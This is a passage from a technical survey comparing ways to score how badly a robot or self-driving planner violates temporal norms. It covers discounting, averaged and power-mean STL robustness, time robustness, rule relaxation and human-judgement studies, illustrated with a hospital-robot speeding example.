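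In the glass scenario, the average would favour vacuuming, because one episode of damage averages out to nothing and a permanently dirty floor doesn't. A single injury to a person would also average out to nothing. Kasenberg and Scheutz conclude that some hybrid might be valuable and leave it to future work. The obvious hybrid would compare long-run averages first and use temporary violations to break ties, but a planner using it would still accept one injury to avoid a slightly dirtier floor for ever.

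### Later planners and learners

Newer work has mostly addressed the amount of computation the method requires and its need for a complete model, and has focused less on discounting. In *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning*, Adam and Eiter (2025) object that Kasenberg and Scheutz compute a norm-compliant policy from scratch. A robot that has already learned a policy may acquire a new norm while it is working, and retraining takes too long. Adam and Eiter's system instead corrects the existing policy while the robot works. It plans the next k steps using answer set programming, a form of logic programming suited to search problems, and can replan at every step.

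Their measure adds up the penalties for every violation in the worst course of events that could follow. Among the plans with the lowest worst-case total, the system picks the one closest to what the robot had learned to do. The formula has no discount factor, although a designer could make the penalties depend on time. In the broken-glass example, a worst-case measure would penalize risk more heavily than an average would. If the robot left the glass for one step without a warning, the total penalty would be 40,001 instead of 5,001, because the person might walk in.

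But with the limited horizon, the robot postpones again. With k = 2 and a person who has been told about the glass, the penalty for leaving it is at most 7, including the interruption, while the penalty for vacuuming is 200, so the robot would choose to leave the glass each time it planned. Adam and Eiter see a related problem in their test game, where an agent has to cross a board without stepping on frogs. Looking two steps ahead can keep the frogs safe, but the agent may never reach its target.

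A group at TU Wien works on agents that learn norms through penalties. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, penalise violations instead of rewarding compliance. Rewards had created a different kind of delay, because an agent that earns something for every step of compliance has a reason to drag out its task. Their later paper, *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, treats each norm as a separate objective so that designers would not have to set the penalties by trial and error.

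Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) extend the approach to larger problems in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*. They note that most earlier methods store a value for every state-action pair in a table, which limits them to small worlds. They instead use neural networks to estimate the values or the policy, and test this on Pac-Man, in a maze with 55 food pellets and two ghosts. The exact calculation of penalties no longer works at that size, so they search for suitable penalties by sampling.

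Their agent maximises a discounted total of rewards and penalties, so a late violation still reduces the total less than an early one. What counts as one violation depends on the kind of norm. If the norm must hold continuously, the agent incurs a penalty at every step where the norm doesn't hold. If the norm sets a deadline, the agent incurs one penalty for missing it, and the automaton then resets. A hospital robot with a deadline for answering a call would incur the same penalty for answering a minute late as for never answering.

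### Learning the weights from behaviour

All these planners need weights, but few people could say whether harm to a robot is 200 times as bad as a dirty room. In *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, Kasenberg and Scheutz infer the weights from demonstrations. Given a list of candidate norms and some recorded behaviour, their algorithm searches for the weights under which the best norm-following policy would most closely resemble that behaviour.

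For any set of weights, the learner computes the expected violation cost of each action. It then forms a policy that picks each action with probability proportional to e^(−β × cost), so lower-cost actions are more likely, and a larger β strengthens this preference. The learner measures the gap between this policy and the demonstrated one using relative entropy, a standard measure from information theory, and adjusts the weights step by step to shrink the gap.

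The test world was a grid of three by three cells. The agent started in the bottom-left corner, and its norms were to be always in the "good" top-left cell, with weight w₁, and never in the "bad" cell between the two, with weight w₂. Its moves succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise went in one of the other directions. The best route depends on the ratio of the weights:

| w₂/w₁ | Best behaviour |
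|---|---|
| below about 1.82 | go straight through the bad cell |
| 1.82 to 9.5 | go round it through the centre |
| 9.5 to 14 | go round by the right-hand edge |
| above 14 | ignore the good cell and stay away from the bad one |

Kasenberg and Scheutz chose one pair of weights from each range and recorded ten runs of ten steps. They also gave the learner two false norms, the opposites of the real ones. In the first three cases, the learner assigned the false norms almost no weight and reproduced the demonstrator's policy exactly. In the fourth, it gave a weight of 0.066 to avoiding the good cell and got some moves wrong.

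The weights themselves were less accurate. When both true weights were 0.5, the learner returned 0.668 and 0.332. Any ratio below 1.82 produces the same behaviour, so the learner could not narrow the ratio further from the demonstrations. A robot that used these weights in a new building might therefore resolve a conflict differently from the person it learned from. More varied demonstrations would help, as Kasenberg and Scheutz point out, but the computation again grows exponentially with the number of norms.

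The learner also takes the discount factor as given. In the scenario with the phone call, a person who vacuums up the glass might not mind a few scratches, or might mind them a lot but care about the state of the floor next month. If the learner assumes a factor of 0.99, this behaviour implies that damage has a weight below about 104, but with a factor of 0.999 the weight could be as high as about 1,004. The demonstrations in the grid came from Kasenberg and Scheutz's own planner, so the learner's assumptions were guaranteed to be correct there.

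Kasenberg (2018), in *Learning and Obeying Conflicting Norms in Stochastic Domains*, planned to learn the norms and their weights together. His method for finding norms also uses violation cost. A formula is a good explanation of someone's behaviour if it is simple and the behaviour violates it much less than random behaviour would.

Both methods can find only what the violation cost can express. Kasenberg and Scheutz describe as critical their assumption that the badness of a violation depends mainly on how long it lasts, and they say it is likely false for real moral norms. If a nurse tolerates a robot that drifts slightly over the speed limit for a minute but stops one that races past a patient for a second, no single weight on "always keep to the limit" will reproduce both reactions.

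## Combining the size and duration of a violation, from 2019

A nurse who minds one second of severe speeding more than a minute of slight speeding is weighing the size of a violation against its duration. Neither the robustness margin nor a count of violating steps accounts for both.

The simplest measure that uses both size and duration adds up the excess over all steps. The four hospital routes then score 0.8 (A), 0.6 (B), 1.0 (C) and 0.5 (D), so D is the least bad, followed by B, A and C. Plan C comes last because it is moderately bad in both size and duration. With one-second steps, the total is also how many metres further the robot travels while speeding than it would have at the limit.

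### Averages in place of the minimum

In *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019) replaced every minimum and maximum in the margin with an average. Some earlier scores averaged over time but kept the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or". In *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019), Mehdipour and colleagues name the two faults they wanted to remove. Locality means a single time point sets the score, and masking means the other parts of the formula contribute nothing to it.

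The new score η lies between −1 and 1. The designer first scales every signal to that range, and each comparison with a threshold scores half the difference between the signal and the threshold. A violated formula then scores as follows:

| Violated formula | Score |
|---|---|
| φ₁ and … and φₘ | the average of the m scores, with every positive score set to 0 |
| G[a,b] φ | the same average, taken over the steps in the window |
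| φ₁ or … or φₘ | 1 − ((1 − η₁) × … × (1 − ηₘ))^(1/m) |
| F[a,b] φ | the same expression, taken over the steps in the window |

The last two rows use a geometric mean, which multiplies the values and takes a root. For satisfied formulas, the two kinds of average are swapped.

If the designer expresses speed as a share of the robot's top speed of 2 m/s, plan A scores −0.020, B −0.015, C −0.025 and D −0.0125. The plans rank in the same order as they do by total excess, because every plan's excess is divided by the same top speed and the same ten steps. Each further step of speeding lowers the score, so a robot that has just broken the limit now has a reason to slow down.

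The average also removes the count's bias towards short, severe violations. If a robot needs to get 0.6 metres further than it would at the speed limit, moving at 1.1 m/s for six seconds gets the same score as moving at 1.6 m/s for one second.

Averaging suits "always" better than "eventually". Suppose two robots each have ten steps to reach a bed, and neither gets there. The first comes close once, scoring −0.1 at that step and −0.5 at the other nine. The second keeps its distance and scores −0.4 at every step. The first robot has the better margin, at −0.1 against −0.4, but the second has the better averaged score, at −0.40 against −0.45, even though the norm required only one successful step.

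### What Mehdipour and colleagues proved

Their main theorem is that the score is sound. If "always" is violated, at least one step has a negative score, and compliant steps count as 0, so the average is negative. A score of 0 is inconclusive, as it is for the margin. They also prove that the order of the parts in an "and" makes no difference, that improving one part never lowers the total, and that the usual laws of negation hold. The worst score, −1, occurs only if every part is violated as badly as possible at every relevant step.

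The list does not include a law that lets the writer regroup the parts of a formula, and regrouping changes this score, as it changes Cardona and Vasile's. Suppose a handbook states the speed limit in two clauses, one for the first two seconds, when the robot passes the ward door, and one for the rest of the trip. Together, G[0,1] and G[2,9] require exactly what G[0,9] requires. But each clause now contributes half the score, so a second at the ward door counts four times as much as a later one. The average excess becomes 0.20 metres per second for plan A, 0.04 for B, 0.06 for C and 0.03 for D, and plan A drops from third place to last.

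The score also has a non-zero gradient wherever it is smooth, so a small change at any relevant step changes the total. Optimisation software can use this gradient to improve a trajectory gradually. The score is not smooth where a part of the formula switches between satisfied and violated. *Optimization with Temporal and Logical Specifications via Generalized Mean-based Smooth Robustness Measures* (2024) presents a related score that stays smooth there and is still sound and complete.

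### Planning with the average

The 2019 experiments all used simulated robots on a small map. In one, a robot had to stay in its starting area for five steps, visit two regions in turn and avoid an obstacle. Mehdipour and colleagues first maximised the ordinary margin with the solver Gurobi, which needed 70 yes-or-no variables for a plan of 15 steps. It returned two routes with the same best margin, both of which spent a single step in each region. With the averaged score, the robot stayed in one of the regions for two steps.

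Those extra steps help when the robot is pushed off course. In another experiment, the robot had to visit one region between steps 1 and 5 and a second between steps 6 and 10. One plan maximised a smoothed version of the margin and touched each region once. The other maximised the averaged score and spent two steps in the first region and three in the second. Mehdipour and colleagues added random noise to the control inputs and simulated the result 100 times for different noise levels. The plan based on the smoothed margin failed in 58% of runs, compared with 41% for the plan based on the averaged score.

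The comparison favours averaging, but 41% is still a high failure rate, and averaging was compared with an approximation of the margin, not the exact margin. More importantly, every task in these experiments could be completed without a violation. The results therefore show that averaging finds sturdier ways to comply, but they don't test whether it picks the violation people would consider least bad when one is unavoidable.

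Later work extends the idea to other settings. The weights in *Specifying User Preferences using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* work with any compatible score, so a hospital could give speeding more weight during visiting hours. A Boston University dissertation, *Quantitative temporal logic for safe and robust planning, learning, and control*, applies the arithmetic-geometric mean to time window temporal logic. This language describes sequences of tasks with explicit time windows, and it previously had only yes-or-no verdicts.

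### Sums that lose soundness

A score that sums over time may not match the verdict on whether a plan violates the norm, depending on how the score is defined. Haghighi, Mehdipour and colleagues (2019), in *Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Smooth Cumulative Quantitative Semantics*, proposed cumulative robustness, a score that sums over time and is smooth everywhere. Chen, Vargas de Mendonça and colleagues, in *A General Framework for Robust Quantitative Semantics of Signal Temporal Logic*, later found that cumulative robustness is not sound.

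Their framework splits every score into a positive part, for satisfaction, and a negative part, for violation. One of their soundness conditions is that a violated comparison must have a positive part of exactly zero. Cumulative robustness computes the positive part with a smoothed maximum of the value and 0, which is always above zero. If a robot drives 0.05 m/s over the limit and the smoothing constant is 10, the positive part is about 0.047. A larger constant shrinks the error but does not remove it. Chen and colleagues offer smooth replacements that are exactly zero when the comparison is violated.

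Their conditions leave the designer a lot of freedom. To combine the violations of an "always" norm over time, they accept the largest violation, the smallest, the sum or the integral. They include a score that uses minimums throughout to show how uninformative a sound score can be. All four hospital routes comply at some step, so they all get 0 under that score. The score passes their test because Chen and colleagues treat 0 as ambiguous. But a planner that turns scores into costs would treat all four routes as free of violation, so passing this test is not enough for a violation measure.

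### One exponent between counting and the worst moment

The largest excess, the total excess and the number of violating steps look like three unrelated measures, but a single formula connects them. It raises each excess to an exponent p before adding:

S(p) = x₀^p + x₁^p + … + x₉^p, where xₜ is the excess at step t and compliant steps add 0.

Dividing this sum by the number of steps and taking the p-th root turns it into a power mean. Neither operation changes how the plans rank. The table gives the sums for the four routes, except in the last row, which gives the limit of the sum's p-th root.

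| Exponent | A | B | C | D | Order, least bad first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 2 | A, then C and D nearly tied, B |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 1.90 | 1.41 | 1.00 | A, D, C, B |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.50 | D, B, A, C |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.13 | B, D, C, A |
| very large | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | B, D, C, A |

When p is near 0, every excess raised to p is close to 1, so the sum approaches the number of violating steps. When p is very large, the largest excess outweighs all the others, and the ranking matches that of the robustness margin. Plan A is the least bad for exponents below about 0.60, plan D from there to about 1.20, and plan B above that. From about 1.47 upwards, the full ranking is the same as the margin's, so an exponent of 2 ranks these plans by their worst moments, even though the sum still takes duration into account.

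The exponent p determines how much longer a small violation must last to be as bad as a large one. One second at 0.8 m/s over the limit is as bad as 8^p seconds at 0.1 m/s over, which is about 3 seconds for p = 0.5, 8 seconds for p = 1 and 64 seconds for p = 2. If the nurse prefers a minute at 1.1 m/s to one second at 1.8 m/s, then 8^p must exceed 60, so p must be at least about 1.97. A designer could therefore set p by asking people to compare a few pairs of violations, which is easier than asking them for an exponent.

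The choice of p also affects which plan scores best. When the robot has to gain 0.6 metres on the speed limit within its ten seconds, the best plan for p below 1, such as 0.5, is to gain it all in one burst. For p = 1, every way of dividing the excess scores the same. For p above 1, such as 2, the best plan is to spread the excess evenly and drive at 1.06 m/s at every step, which breaks the norm slightly for the whole trip.

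Exponents below 1 also penalize the first small excess heavily. With p = 0.5, exceeding the limit by 0.01 m/s adds 0.1, while exceeding it by 1 m/s adds only 1. This may suit a norm against entering a sterile area, where entering at all does much of the harm, but it suits a speed limit badly if the robot's speed sensor is accurate only to 0.02 m/s.

Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2025), in *Generalized Mean Robustness for Signal Temporal Logic*, build a general class of scores from power means and related averages, and show that it includes many of the scores others had proposed for STL. The designer chooses the parameters according to the desired performance. In the version that Halder and colleagues implemented, the exponent can be any positive number, so a planner can use scores anywhere from near-counting to near-minimum. They set the exponent to 2 for their driving experiments.

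### Averaging across rules

Halder and colleagues accept the power mean as a reasonable way to average violations over time for a simple norm of the form "always p", but they object to using it to combine rules joined by "and". If a trajectory strongly violates one rule, with a score of −100, and barely satisfies another, with a score of 0.1, the power mean with exponent 1 gives about −50. They think this severely understates the violation and hides which rule caused it.

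The halving alone doesn't change which plan scores best, because it applies equally to every plan under the same pair of rules. It matters when someone compares the score with something else, such as a threshold for an acceptable violation or the score of a single norm. A designer could also make any violation look milder by joining the norm to several rules that the robot always obeys.

Averaging does change the ranking when plans spread their violations differently. With exponent 1, a plan that scores −100 on one rule and satisfies the other beats a plan that scores −60 on both, since the averages are −50 and −60. With exponent 2, the averages are about −71 and −60, so the second plan ranks higher, as it does under the minimum. The same exponent determines how size is weighed against duration and how one rule is weighed against another, although these are separate questions. An engineer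 who raised it from 1 to 2 to match the nurse's view of speeding would therefore also have decided, without meaning to, that two moderate violations are better than one severe one.

Halder and colleagues respond with a score called space-left-time robustness, which combines size and time inside each basic rule (a comparison with a threshold) and keeps the ordinary minimum and maximum everywhere else. In their example, the badly broken rule would then set the score of the whole "and", and an engineer could trace the score back to that rule.

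A simpler-looking compromise, averaging over time but taking the minimum across rules, gives equivalent formulas different scores. Suppose a robot on a two-step trip is 0.4 m/s too fast at the first step and 0.4 metres too close to someone at the second. If one norm requires both rules at every step, the worst violation at each step is 0.4, so the average is 0.4. If the hospital instead writes a separate "always" norm for each rule, each violation averages 0.2 over the trip, so the worse of the two is 0.2. Using the minimum both over time and across rules avoids this, as does using the same power mean for both.

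Keeping the minimum also has the drawback of bringing masking back. A plan that scores −100 on one rule and −99 on the other ties with a plan that scores −100 on one and satisfies the other. Whether this matters depends on how many rules the designer puts in one formula. A planner that scores each norm separately and compares the scores afterwards loses less information.

### Shifting a violation in time

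Time robustness, which Donzé and Maler introduced alongside the STL margin, measures duration but not size. For a single comparison at a given step, it is the number of further steps for which the verdict stays the same, positive if the comparison holds and negative if it fails. A second version counts backwards. "And", "or", "always" and "eventually" combine the values with minimums and maximums, as in the margin. *Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* (2021) applies time robustness to control.

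Plan B speeds from step 2 to step 7, so its score at step 2 is −5. This means the robot would still be speeding at step 2 if it ran the same trajectory up to five steps early, but not if it ran it six steps early. The four routes score 0 (A), −5 (B), −1 (C) and −1 (D), the same order as counting gives. The definition has a weakness when time comes in whole steps. Plan A's violation lasts one step, with no further steps to count, so it scores 0, and a planner that penalises only negative scores would treat the plan as compliant. Counting the violating step itself would fix this.

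Time robustness is more useful for deadlines. If the robot must deliver medicine within 300 seconds, it scores −9 for delivering at second 310 and −99 for delivering at second 400. The penalty therefore grows with lateness, provided that the trajectory continues past the deadline. A margin on a true-or-false "delivered" would be −1 in both cases.

The advantage disappears for the norm "answer every request at the next step". In the logic, this means "either there is no request now, or an answer comes at the next step", and the score of an "or" is the better of its two parts' scores. A request that lasts one step makes the first part false for only one step, so that part scores 0. The norm gets the same score whether the robot answers five steps late or never, as it did with erasure. Writing the norm with the proposition "overdue" solves the problem here too.

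For "always", the score depends on the longest unbroken violation, not the total time in violation. Suppose a variant of plan B speeds at steps 2, 3 and 4, obeys the limit at step 5, and speeds again at steps 6, 7 and 8. It still speeds for six seconds by the same amount, so the count and the total excess stay the same, but its time robustness improves from −5 to −2. A planner that maximises time robustness could therefore improve its score by briefly slowing to the limit, without reducing its total speeding.

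This can be right for some norms. If a robot blocks a doorway, three blockages of ten seconds are probably less of a nuisance than one of thirty seconds, because people can get through in between. But in a corridor with a speed limit, every second at 1.1 m/s carries roughly the same risk, and a second within the limit partway through doesn't make the others safer.

### Loosening the rule until the plan complies

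Another approach keeps the trajectory fixed and measures how much one would have to relax the norm for the plan to comply. *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* (Wu and Lyu, 2026) uses it for self-driving cars that would otherwise freeze. The paper cites reports of robotaxis blocking ambulances in San Francisco and Austin. A car in a narrow lane may be unable to yield to the ambulance, stay on its side of the centre line and keep its distance from obstacles at the same time.

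Some rules are non-negotiable, such as the car's physical limits, and the rest are negotiable. Each negotiable rule φ gets an allowance δ, and the plan must have a robustness margin of at least −δ on that rule. The planner minimises the sum of the allowances while keeping the non-negotiable rules strict. If the minimum is 0, the car can obey every rule.

For a single norm, the smallest allowance is the size of the negative robustness margin, so the hospital routes keep the same order as under the margin, with plan B first. The method also sums the allowances across rules, which avoids masking but makes units matter even more than they do for the minimum. If speed and distance are two separate rules, the hurried route from the earlier example needs a total allowance of 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 and the crowded route needs 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, so the crowded route ranks better. With distance in centimetres,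 the totals are 10.4 and 30.1, so the hurried route ranks better.

Many plans can reach the same minimum total while relaxing different rules, with different consequences, so Wu and Lyu add a second stage. Among plans whose total is at or slightly above the minimum, the planner looks for good trade-offs between objectives such as the risk to each nearby road user. They define that risk as the probability of a collision times its severity times the person's vulnerability, which is higher for a pedestrian than for someone in a car. They estimate the probability by simulating variations in how the other road users move, and the severity from the masses and relative speed at impact. In their driving case study, the method avoided the deadlock.

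The same idea works for time limits. Extending a 300-second deadline by 10 seconds makes a delivery at second 310 compliant, so the smallest sufficient extension measures lateness. The idea makes less sense for "always". Suppose the only permitted change is to shorten the period when the speed limit applies by cutting steps from its start or end. Plans A and C then each require cutting 2 steps, D requires 5 and B requires 8. Plan D does worse than C only because its two seconds of speeding are nearer the middle of the trip.

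In a second paper, *Scenario MPC with STL Specifications and Pareto-Based Feasibility Repair*, Wu and Lyu (2026) sort the ways of recovering a plan into relaxing the thresholds, relaxing the time limits and leaving part of the specification unsatisfied. They relax the thresholds, because switching off a rule that has to hold continuously may be unacceptable, even briefly. They also limit how far each rule can be relaxed. If a car must stay 2 metres from other road users and the limit is 1 metre, the car may come as close as 1 metre.

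Within those caps, the planner minimises a separate cost for each of the other road users instead of the total relaxation, because the total doesn't show who bears the consequences. For example, braking hard may reduce the risk to the car itself but endanger the driver close behind. The planner looks for plans where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. Wu and Lyu report that the method recovered workable plans with safe behaviour in two driving scenarios.

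With this objective, the size of a violation matters only if it exceeds the cap, and plans within the cap are ranked by their costs to other people. If the hospital allowed the robot to exceed its speed limit by up to 0.3 m/s, plans A and C would be unacceptable, and plans B and D would be equally acceptable unless they imposed different costs on patients or staff. The robot could also exceed the limit by the full 0.3 m/s when 0.1 m/s would be enough, as long as nobody else's cost went up.

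## Checking the measures against human judgement, from 2021

The nurse in the speeding example is hypothetical, and few researchers have asked people how they rank violations. The evidence comes mostly from research on self-driving cars, and it doesn't settle how people weigh the size of a violation against its duration.

### Choosing the more reasonable drive

Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021), in *The Reasonable Crowd*, created 576 simulated drives through 92 traffic scenarios. They recruited 65 annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. For each pair of drives, an annotator watched two videos of a car handling the same situation and picked the more reasonable drive. To qualify, annotators had to have driven more than 20,000 miles in North America and passed a test on easy pairs. Together they gave 40,560 answers on 1,682 pairs, or about 24 per pair.

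The average drive broke four of the 14 driving rules in the study, and only about 4% of drives broke none. The annotators were therefore mostly choosing between drives that both broke rules, as a planner must choose between violating plans when no plan complies. More than 90% of annotators agreed on 763 pairs of drives, but they split 60–40 or closer on 180 pairs.

From these answers, Helou and colleagues worked out which drive in each pair the crowd preferred, and then tested how often various models made the same choice. Every model worked from the same 14 violation scores, one for each rule:

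- The rulebook, which experts wrote without seeing the answers, looks at the most important rule that each drive breaks and prefers the drive whose rule matters less. If it is the same rule, the lower violation score wins. The rulebook could not compare 118 pairs, so a small decision tree settled those.
- Logistic regression adds up the differences between the two drives' scores, with weights learned from the answers.
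- A decision tree splits the pairs by one rule at a time, and a random forest takes a majority vote among many such trees.

| Model | All pairs | Annotators split 60–40 or closer | More than 90% agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 82.3% | 60.9% | 93.3% |
| Logistic regression | 79.1% | 54.3% | 90.4% |
| Rulebook with decision tree | 78.4% | 57.4% | 86.8% |
| Decision tree | 76.4% | 56.5% | 86.4% |

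Guessing would match the crowd's preference on half of the pairs, and the median annotator matched it on 84.1%. The last three models differ by less than three points, about as much as each one varied between test runs. Violation scores predict much of what people find reasonable.

### One score for size and duration

The scores for speeding and for driving on the wrong side of the road combine the size of the violation with its duration. For speeding, Helou and colleagues give the L2 norm of the excess over the limit as an example, which ranks violations in the same order as the power mean with exponent 2. Six other scores depend on size: how far the car strays out of its lane or off the road, how close it comes to pedestrians on or off the road, and how severe a collision with a person or a vehicle is. For the remaining six rules, the paper describes what triggers a violation but not what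 makes it worse.

The study can't separate the effect of a violation's size from that of its duration, because it scores each rule in only one way. Most drives also break several rules at once, and the rulebook compares two speeding scores only when the speed limit is the most important rule that both drives break. The results therefore don't show whether counting seconds of speeding instead would have changed the accuracy. Other researchers could test this on the published dataset, but few pairs of drives may be informative about a single rule, because Helou and colleagues chose the scenarios to bring out trade-offs between rules.

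Some of the crowd's disagreements with the rulebook concern the size of a violation. In one pair of drives, all 14 annotators accepted a minor case of driving on the wrong side of the road to avoid a large violation of the clearance to vehicles on the right, although the rulebook ranks keeping to the correct side above that clearance. In another, 33 of 34 preferred the drive with the worse score for clearance to pedestrians, because the car in the other drive was going much faster. The rule already requires more clearance at higher speeds, but apparently the increase is too small. Although neither example holds duration fixed, they suggest that people care how large a violation is, and that a designer can easily measure its size in the wrong way.

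### Fitting a penalty to driving styles

In *Encoding Human Driving Styles in Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Karlsson, van Waveren and colleagues (2021) wrote STL formulas based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formal model of safe driving, and combined them with a penalty that uses the formulas' robustness. They calibrated the penalty's parameters to produce aggressive, neutral and defensive driving. In *Paper Accepted ICRA 2021*, van Waveren reports that people perceived the results as distinct driving styles. People's preferences among the styles differed and correlated with how they described their own driving.

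The researchers fitted the penalty to styles they already had in mind, and participants judged the resulting drives. The study therefore shows that changing the parameters alters a robot's behaviour in ways people notice, but not that people see a drive with a higher penalty as a worse violation. Someone can also prefer an aggressive drive while agreeing that it breaks the rules more. Any measure fitted to human judgement also needs to account for differences between people, since an exponent fitted to the average answer might suit neither cautious nor hurried people.

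### Can people approve a measure by reading it?

Two experiments at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory give reason to doubt that a hospital unable to run such a study could instead rely on its staff to read and approve a norm and its measure.

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 people a game of capture the flag on a grid, along with STL constraints on the blue team's plans. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the constraints would win, whether some would lose, or whether no plan could meet them. They saw the constraints as formulas, as indented English text or as decision trees. On average they got 45% of their 30 questions right. They tended to prefer the English version, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy.

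Participants usually recognised valid constraints, but when the constraints allowed blue to lose, they wrongly approved them more often than not. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped after finding one winning plan. Participants more familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher (a rank correlation of 0.28), but the 13 who knew the field well were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

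In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve on this by making people show their work. Their 55 participants each judged ten sets of constraints as valid or invalid, so guessing would score 50%. A control group only had to answer. Two other groups had to draw three winning routes before they could approve the constraints, or one losing route before they could reject them. For one of these groups, software also checked that the routes met the constraints.

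The control group scored 62%, the group that drew routes without a check 66%, and the group with the check 67%. These differences were not significant, and drawing routes roughly doubled the time people spent. Without the check, 34% of the routes did not meet the constraints. When the constraints were faulty, routes that met them accompanied wrong answers more often than right ones. Apparently, a few good routes can reassure people that the constraints are correct even when the constraints also allow a bad route.

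Participants in both experiments only had to judge which plans a specification permits. To approve a violation measure, a reader must also predict how it will rank the forbidden plans. "Answer every request at the next step" and "no request is ever overdue" permit the same plans, but if the planner scores violations by erasing steps, only the second penalises a late robot for delaying further. A nurse could fully understand both formulas and still miss this difference. Neither experiment tested whether people can predict these rankings, but doing so is probably no easier than the judgements they got wrong.

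It would make more sense to show people pairs of plans and ask whether they agree with the measure's ranking. Siu and colleagues recommend exploring the use of example runs alongside specifications. Hurley and colleagues suggest having software generate plans that only just satisfy a specification, so that people see the edge cases. For a violation measure, the useful pairs are those that competing measures rank in opposite orders.

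### Leaving it to experts or data

Halder and colleagues acknowledge that user studies have cast doubt on how readable STL is, but reply that in engineering practice, experts write the specifications or engineers derive them from data. Hurley and colleagues themselves concede that complete novices would presumably not check specifications in real operations.

The reply is fair about writing formulas, but experts need help too. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, a tool that can generate an example signal satisfying a formula, so that the formula's writer can check it against what they meant. The paper's authors, who have backgrounds in logic, found the tool useful for their own formulas.

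Knowing the logic also doesn't tell an expert which violations other people mind most. *VehicleArena* (2026), a simulated city for testing driving agents, deducts 5 points for a speeding episode of one to five seconds and 20 for a longer one, regardless of how far the car exceeds the limit. Under this schedule the hospital robot would lose 20 points for plan B and 5 for each of the others, so plan A's burst at nearly twice the limit would count the same as plan D's mild one. Nothing in the logic supports this schedule over the alternatives, though it may be a sensible choice for a benchmark.

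Tumova and colleagues describe methods that learn formulas from examples of good behaviour, and sometimes bad behaviour. These labels show whether behaviour complies with a norm, but not which of two violations is worse. Learning that requires comparisons like those in *The Reasonable Crowd*, or demonstrations of how people resolve conflicts between norms, which Kasenberg and Scheutz used to infer norm weights.

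A good fit to the data is not enough for approval either. For one pair of drives, Helou and colleagues' random forest, the most accurate model in the table above, ranked the one in which the car hits a pedestrian above the one in which it hits another vehicle. Of the 34 annotators who compared these drives, 29 preferred the one in which the car hits the other vehicle.

### The missing comparison

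None of these studies isolates the choice between a brief, large violation and a long, slight one, or between an early violation and a late one. The planning literature from 2025 and 2026 doesn't seem to contain such an experiment either, though psychologists may have run one under another name.

A related paper, *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (2025), is about how people's sense of risk changes during an automated drive. It cites research on duration neglect, people's tendency to give little weight to how long an experience lasted when they look back on it. It also cites work on the peak-end rule, which is that people judge a past experience largely by its most intense moment and its end.

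If people judged the hospital routes by the peak-end rule, which averages the largest excess and the final one, plan B would score 0.05, D 0.125, A 0.4 and C 0.5. Plan C would come last because the robot is still speeding when the run ends. A discounted count with a factor of 0.8 ranks plan C first for the same reason. But the peak-end rule describes how people remember their own experiences, so it may not apply to how they judge a robot's conduct.

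An experiment could use plans A to D. Participants would see two routes at a time and say which robot broke the speed limit less seriously. The table shows the answer each measure predicts.

| Pair | Worst moment | Violating steps | Total excess | Discounted count (0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | B | A | B | A |
| A or C | C | A | A | C |
| A or D | D | A | D | A |
| B or C | B | C | B | C |
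| B or D | B | D | D | D |
| C or D | D | tie | D | C |

No two columns match, so consistent answers to the six questions would distinguish these four measures. But someone who prefers D to C might dislike either the larger excess in C or its coming at the end. Comparing plan D with a copy whose two seconds of speeding are moved to steps 8 and 9 would isolate the effect of timing. The undiscounted measures all score the two plans the same, a discounted count ranks the copy as better, and the peak-end rule ranks the original as better.

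The six pairs also can't distinguish the worst moment from a power mean with exponent 2, because both rank the plans in the same order. To tell them apart, the experimenter could use longer routes and extend plan B's slight speeding until participants find it as bad as plan A's single second. The number of seconds this takes gives each participant's exponent. Participants who never find it as bad are judging by the worst moment.

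Adding a discount factor to the power sum gives one formula that can describe each participant:

severity = x₀^p + γ·x₁^p + γ²·x₂^p + …, where xₜ is again the excess at step t.

The exponent p shows how the person weighs size against duration, and γ shows how they treat timing. If γ were above 1, they would be judging late violations more harshly than early ones, which no planner that discounts violations allows for. Fitting the formula to each participant separately would show whether people fall into groups, as the study of driving styles suggests they might.

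Helou and colleagues warn that annotators find it hard to judge speed in a simulation. Few people could see the difference between 1.0 and 1.1 m/s, so the video should display the robot's speed next to the limit, or plan B might look lawful. All four robots should also cover the same distance, or participants may favour the one that travels furthest. If each covers 8 metres in the ten seconds, the average speed during the lawful steps ranges from 0.35 m/s for plan B to 0.69 m/s for plan A.

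The experimenter could then repeat the questions with a norm of the same form but a different kind of harm, such as a load limit on a floor that can crack. If the same people's answers imply a higher exponent for the floor than for the corridor, a designer would have to choose the measure separately for each norm, even when the formulas are identical in form.

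## Comparing the measures on traffic rules, from 2022

Instead of running such an experiment, researchers have had a planner minimise each measure in turn and compared how a simulated car drives. They mostly use traffic rules, partly because lawmakers have already written them down, though turning the rules into formulas still takes judgement. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), first collect statutes, court decisions and lawyers' advice, then restate each rule in precise ordinary language, including the situation in which it applies. *A Qualitative Analysis of the German Road Traffic Regulations (StVO)* (2025) points out that existing translations usually cover only a limited part of the rules.

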